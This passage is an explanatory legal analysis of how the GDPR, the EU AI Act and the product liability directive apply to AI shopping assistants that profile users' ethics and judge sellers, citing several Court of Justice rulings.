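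The user's agreement doesn't cover everyone affected, either. A shopping assistant's engine also judges sellers, who never agreed to it and may never learn of its judgement. If a widely used engine rejects a seller, that seller loses all of the engine's users at once and has nobody to ask why. Human shoppers also judge sellers privately and owe them no explanation, but each shopper's decision loses the seller only one customer.

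### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A refused loan would count as a significant effect, and a profile that steers hundreds of choices might too, but a single cookie banner is surely too trivial.

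Article 22 may apply even if the engine's output is called an interpretation rather than a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks. The banks made the final lending decisions, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies ethical profiles for other companies' software to act on.

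People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a formula is not enough. An engine's one-sentence rationale is easy to understand, but it might still fail this test because it may not describe how the model reached the verdict.

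Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data "revealing" religious or philosophical beliefs, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. Whether an ethical profile counts depends on what is in it:

- A setting for Jewish dietary law, like the one in Watson and colleagues' prototype, plainly reveals a religious belief.
- A vegan setting may reveal a philosophical one. A British employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as a protected belief in 2020, though under equality law.
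- A privacy score of 2 out of 5 probably reveals no belief by itself.
- The label "utilitarian" looks like a philosophical belief, even if the user has never heard the word.

Two rulings make it risky to assume that a profile is exempt. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if protected information can be inferred from them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A profile that mistakenly records the model's morals as the user's could therefore still be sensitive data about the user. The law is not settled, but a cautious developer would ask for explicit consent. Keeping the profile on the user's device may help because the GDPR exempts purely personal use, but companies that provide the means of processing remain covered.

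The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes more specific duties, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. People must be able to oversee and override the systems while staying alert to automation bias. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

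Personal shopping assistants are not on the list of high-risk uses, so probably none of these duties apply to the traveller's engine. An employer who used the same engine to judge job applicants would have all of them. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether a well-known scale of machine morality, from machines that merely have ethical effects to full moral agents, is still useful for regulation under the Act. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so an engine's skill at moral reasoning makes little difference to its maker's duties.

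The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date when the rules for the listed high-risk uses would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Developers should check the current consolidated texts before relying on any of these provisions.

The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers systems that classify people over time by their behaviour or inferred personality, if this leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The ban could well cover a landlord who rejected applicants because of the ethical profiles in their shopping assistants.

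Compensation is harder to get. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, and a profile that wrongly describes someone as careless causes none of these. The traveller's better option is probably the GDPR, which also covers non-material damage. The claim would usually be against the company that decides why and how to process the data, which here is more likely the one running the assistant than the one that made the model. The traveller would still have to prove actual damage, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the rules is not enough by itself.
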